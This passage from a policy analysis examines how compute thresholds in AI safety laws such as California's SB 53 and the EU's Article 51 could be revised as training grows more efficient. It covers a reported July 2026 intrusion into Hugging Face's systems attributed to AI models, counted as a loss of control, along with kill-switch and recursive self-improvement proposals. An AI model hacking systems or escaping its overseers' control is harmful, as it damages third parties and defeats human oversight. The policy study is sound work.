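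An agency could improve the guess by repeating Patel and Han's experiment every year, under a published protocol and at several sizes of training run, and using the measured rate in the formula. Companies would then find the resulting number harder to dispute, though they could still dispute the measurement.

Alternatively, the law could set its threshold relative to the leading models, for example at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This would keep the number of covered models fairly steady, which suits a small regulator. It would also follow SB 53's instruction to its reviewers to cover models "at the frontier".

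A threshold tied to the largest training run covers a fixed danger poorly, for the same reason as the EU's comparison with the most advanced models. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, the threshold rises at the same rate, while the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls, perhaps threefold a year. The ratio between the two then grows about 14-fold a year.

The leading developer could also raise the threshold for the whole industry with one enormous run, and outsiders might not know how big it was. Nesov's estimate of the training compute for the original Opus 4 models fell from 3.0×10^26 to 7.3×10^25 after Anthropic's disclosure. If they had been the largest models, a threshold set at a tenth of their compute would have fallen from 3.0×10^25 to 7.3×10^24, even though no one had trained a new model. Drafters could reduce both problems by basing the threshold on the average of the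 five largest runs that developers report to the regulator, with penalties for false reports.

### Expiry

An expiry date forces a decision, since the rule lapses if nobody renews it. That gives the advantage to anyone who wants the rule to end. Japan no longer wanted the naval limits by the time governments had to renew them at the 1935 conference, and the limits on total tonnage lapsed.

A more recent American case involved far less disagreement. The federal security programme for chemical plants used threshold quantities of dangerous chemicals to decide which sites to examine. Congress had to renew the programme periodically. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator objected to passing the extension quickly, and the programme lapsed within days.

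Drafters can avoid this by making the threshold figure expire while the law stays in force. For example, the figure could fall to a third of its value if nobody sets a new one within two years. Developers who preferred a higher threshold would then have a reason to bring the question to a vote. SB 1047 instead kept the old figures until the agency acted, so anyone content with them could keep them by delaying the agency's decision.

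The Commission's power under Article 51(3) lasts for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission has to report on how it has used the power by about November 2028.

### Predictable figures and accurate ones

We can compare the methods by applying the earlier formula with a threefold yearly gain. Only California's delay comes from an actual timetable. For the EU, we assume that the Commission takes six months to prepare an act and that the objection period lasts six more.

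| Method | Who decides | Delay before a new figure applies | Interval | Greatest drift | Who can block or bend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, then a statute, as in SB 53 | Legislature and governor | 19 months | 1 year | 17-fold | Either house, the governor, or lobbyists who persuade them not to vote |
| Agency act, as in the EU | Commission | 12 months | 1 year, if it acted yearly | 9-fold | Parliament or Council; governments and companies beforehand |
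| Formula fed by a yearly measurement | Legislature, once | 3 months | 1 year | 4-fold | Whoever supplies or disputes the measurements |
| Expiry and renewal by statute | Legislature | 12 months | 2 years | 27-fold | Anyone able to delay the renewal |

More frequent changes make it harder for developers to plan. A company that budgets for a training run of 5×10^25 operations needs to know whether the rules will cover it when the run ends, perhaps a year later.

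Publishing a schedule in advance would answer much of this objection. Developers who already know next year's figure can plan for a moving threshold as easily as for a fixed one. The agency could still have the power to depart from the schedule after an unexpected advance, provided it gave written reasons and a few months' notice.

Drafters could also choose a fixed figure with its whole lifetime in mind. If an ability takes 10^26 operations today and will take 1.1×10^25 in two years, a threshold of 3.3×10^25 would stay within about a factor of three of the right figure throughout. A threshold of 1.1×10^25 would cover the ability for the full two years, but at first it would also cover many harmless models. The lower figure makes more sense for a reporting or testing law than for a licensing law.

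The fairest rule for a training run already under way is to apply the threshold in force when it began, but a developer could then start a nominal run before the threshold is lowered and keep adding to it for years. Applying the old threshold for a limited time, perhaps 12 months, would protect genuine projects and prevent this.

Advance notice has an extra drawback for a cap, because developers who know that the maximum will fall next January have a reason to finish their biggest runs in December.

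### California's November 2026 report

Some failures in the summer of 2026 had little to do with the compute figure. The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems involved 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to an account quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. KQED reported that OpenAI attributed the intrusion to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

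State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Mission Local. The law counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, which may explain their decision. McCandlish blamed the 10^26 figure for leaving the incident unregulated, but a lower figure would not have changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

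In September, California Governor Newsom used *Executive Order N-9-26* to ask the Government Operations Agency for advice on strengthening the state's AI safety laws, separately from the Department of Technology's yearly review. He asked about putting independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories, checking the safety documents those companies file, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. He also asked for a wider definition of reportable incidents that would include the recent losses of control.

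The agency's report came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its recommendations:

- baseline standards set by the state for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment
- wider incident reporting, verified plans for containing a dangerous model, and emergency powers for officials to have one switched off at once
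- a state power to limit how far companies pursue or rely on recursive self-improvement

None of these alters the 10^26 figure, but errors in it would matter less if standards applied to all AI companies. A model trained with 9×10^25 operations would no longer be exempt from every duty. Legislators would still need to decide which requirements a two-person start-up could reasonably meet, and they might bring back a size threshold to do so.

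The shutdown power also deals with incidents that move too fast for any revision procedure. Even the fastest revision method in the table takes months, and the July intrusion was over in five days.

Johnson's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that Newsom presented the recommendations as a blueprint for state legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. The Department of Technology's first report is due the same month, so legislators could put both sets of advice into one bill.

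### Slowing the research that erodes a threshold

The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would address a cause of drift. If AI systems design better training methods without waiting for people, the yearly gain could rise well above fourfold, and even yearly revisions would fall behind. The governor's summary describes recursive self-improvement as an AI model designing its successor "without human input". A company could easily avoid a statute with that wording by having an engineer approve each step. Drafters would do better to limit the share of research that AI carries out, or the compute it uses to do so.

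The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, goes much further in its 2025 draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Better training methods are an obvious target because they allow smaller runs to produce the models the cap was meant to prevent.

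Slower research would give any revision procedure more time. With a threefold gain each year, a threshold becomes nine times too high in two years. If a ban cut the yearly gain to 1.3-fold, that would take more than eight years. The parties could then revise their figures at occasional conferences, as the naval powers did.

Enforcing such a ban would be very hard. Patel and Han's largest runs took 10^19 operations, which a single 2023-type chip can perform in about seven hours, too little for any data-centre monitoring system to detect. Governments would have to watch researchers as well as hardware, and an American ban on publishing methods would face a First Amendment challenge. The prohibited work also overlaps with ordinary engineering, since methods that make dangerous models cheaper to train do the same for harmless ones.

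The cap on training runs would help enforce the ban on research. If Davidson is right that many improvements show their full value only in large runs, researchers limited to 10^24 operations could not easily discover or confirm them. They could still find improvements that work at small scale, so the coalition would still have to lower its thresholds from time to time.

California could not achieve much of this alone. A state limit might slow research at companies the state can regulate, but developers elsewhere would keep finding better methods. Once someone published one, the compute needed for a dangerous ability would fall in California too.
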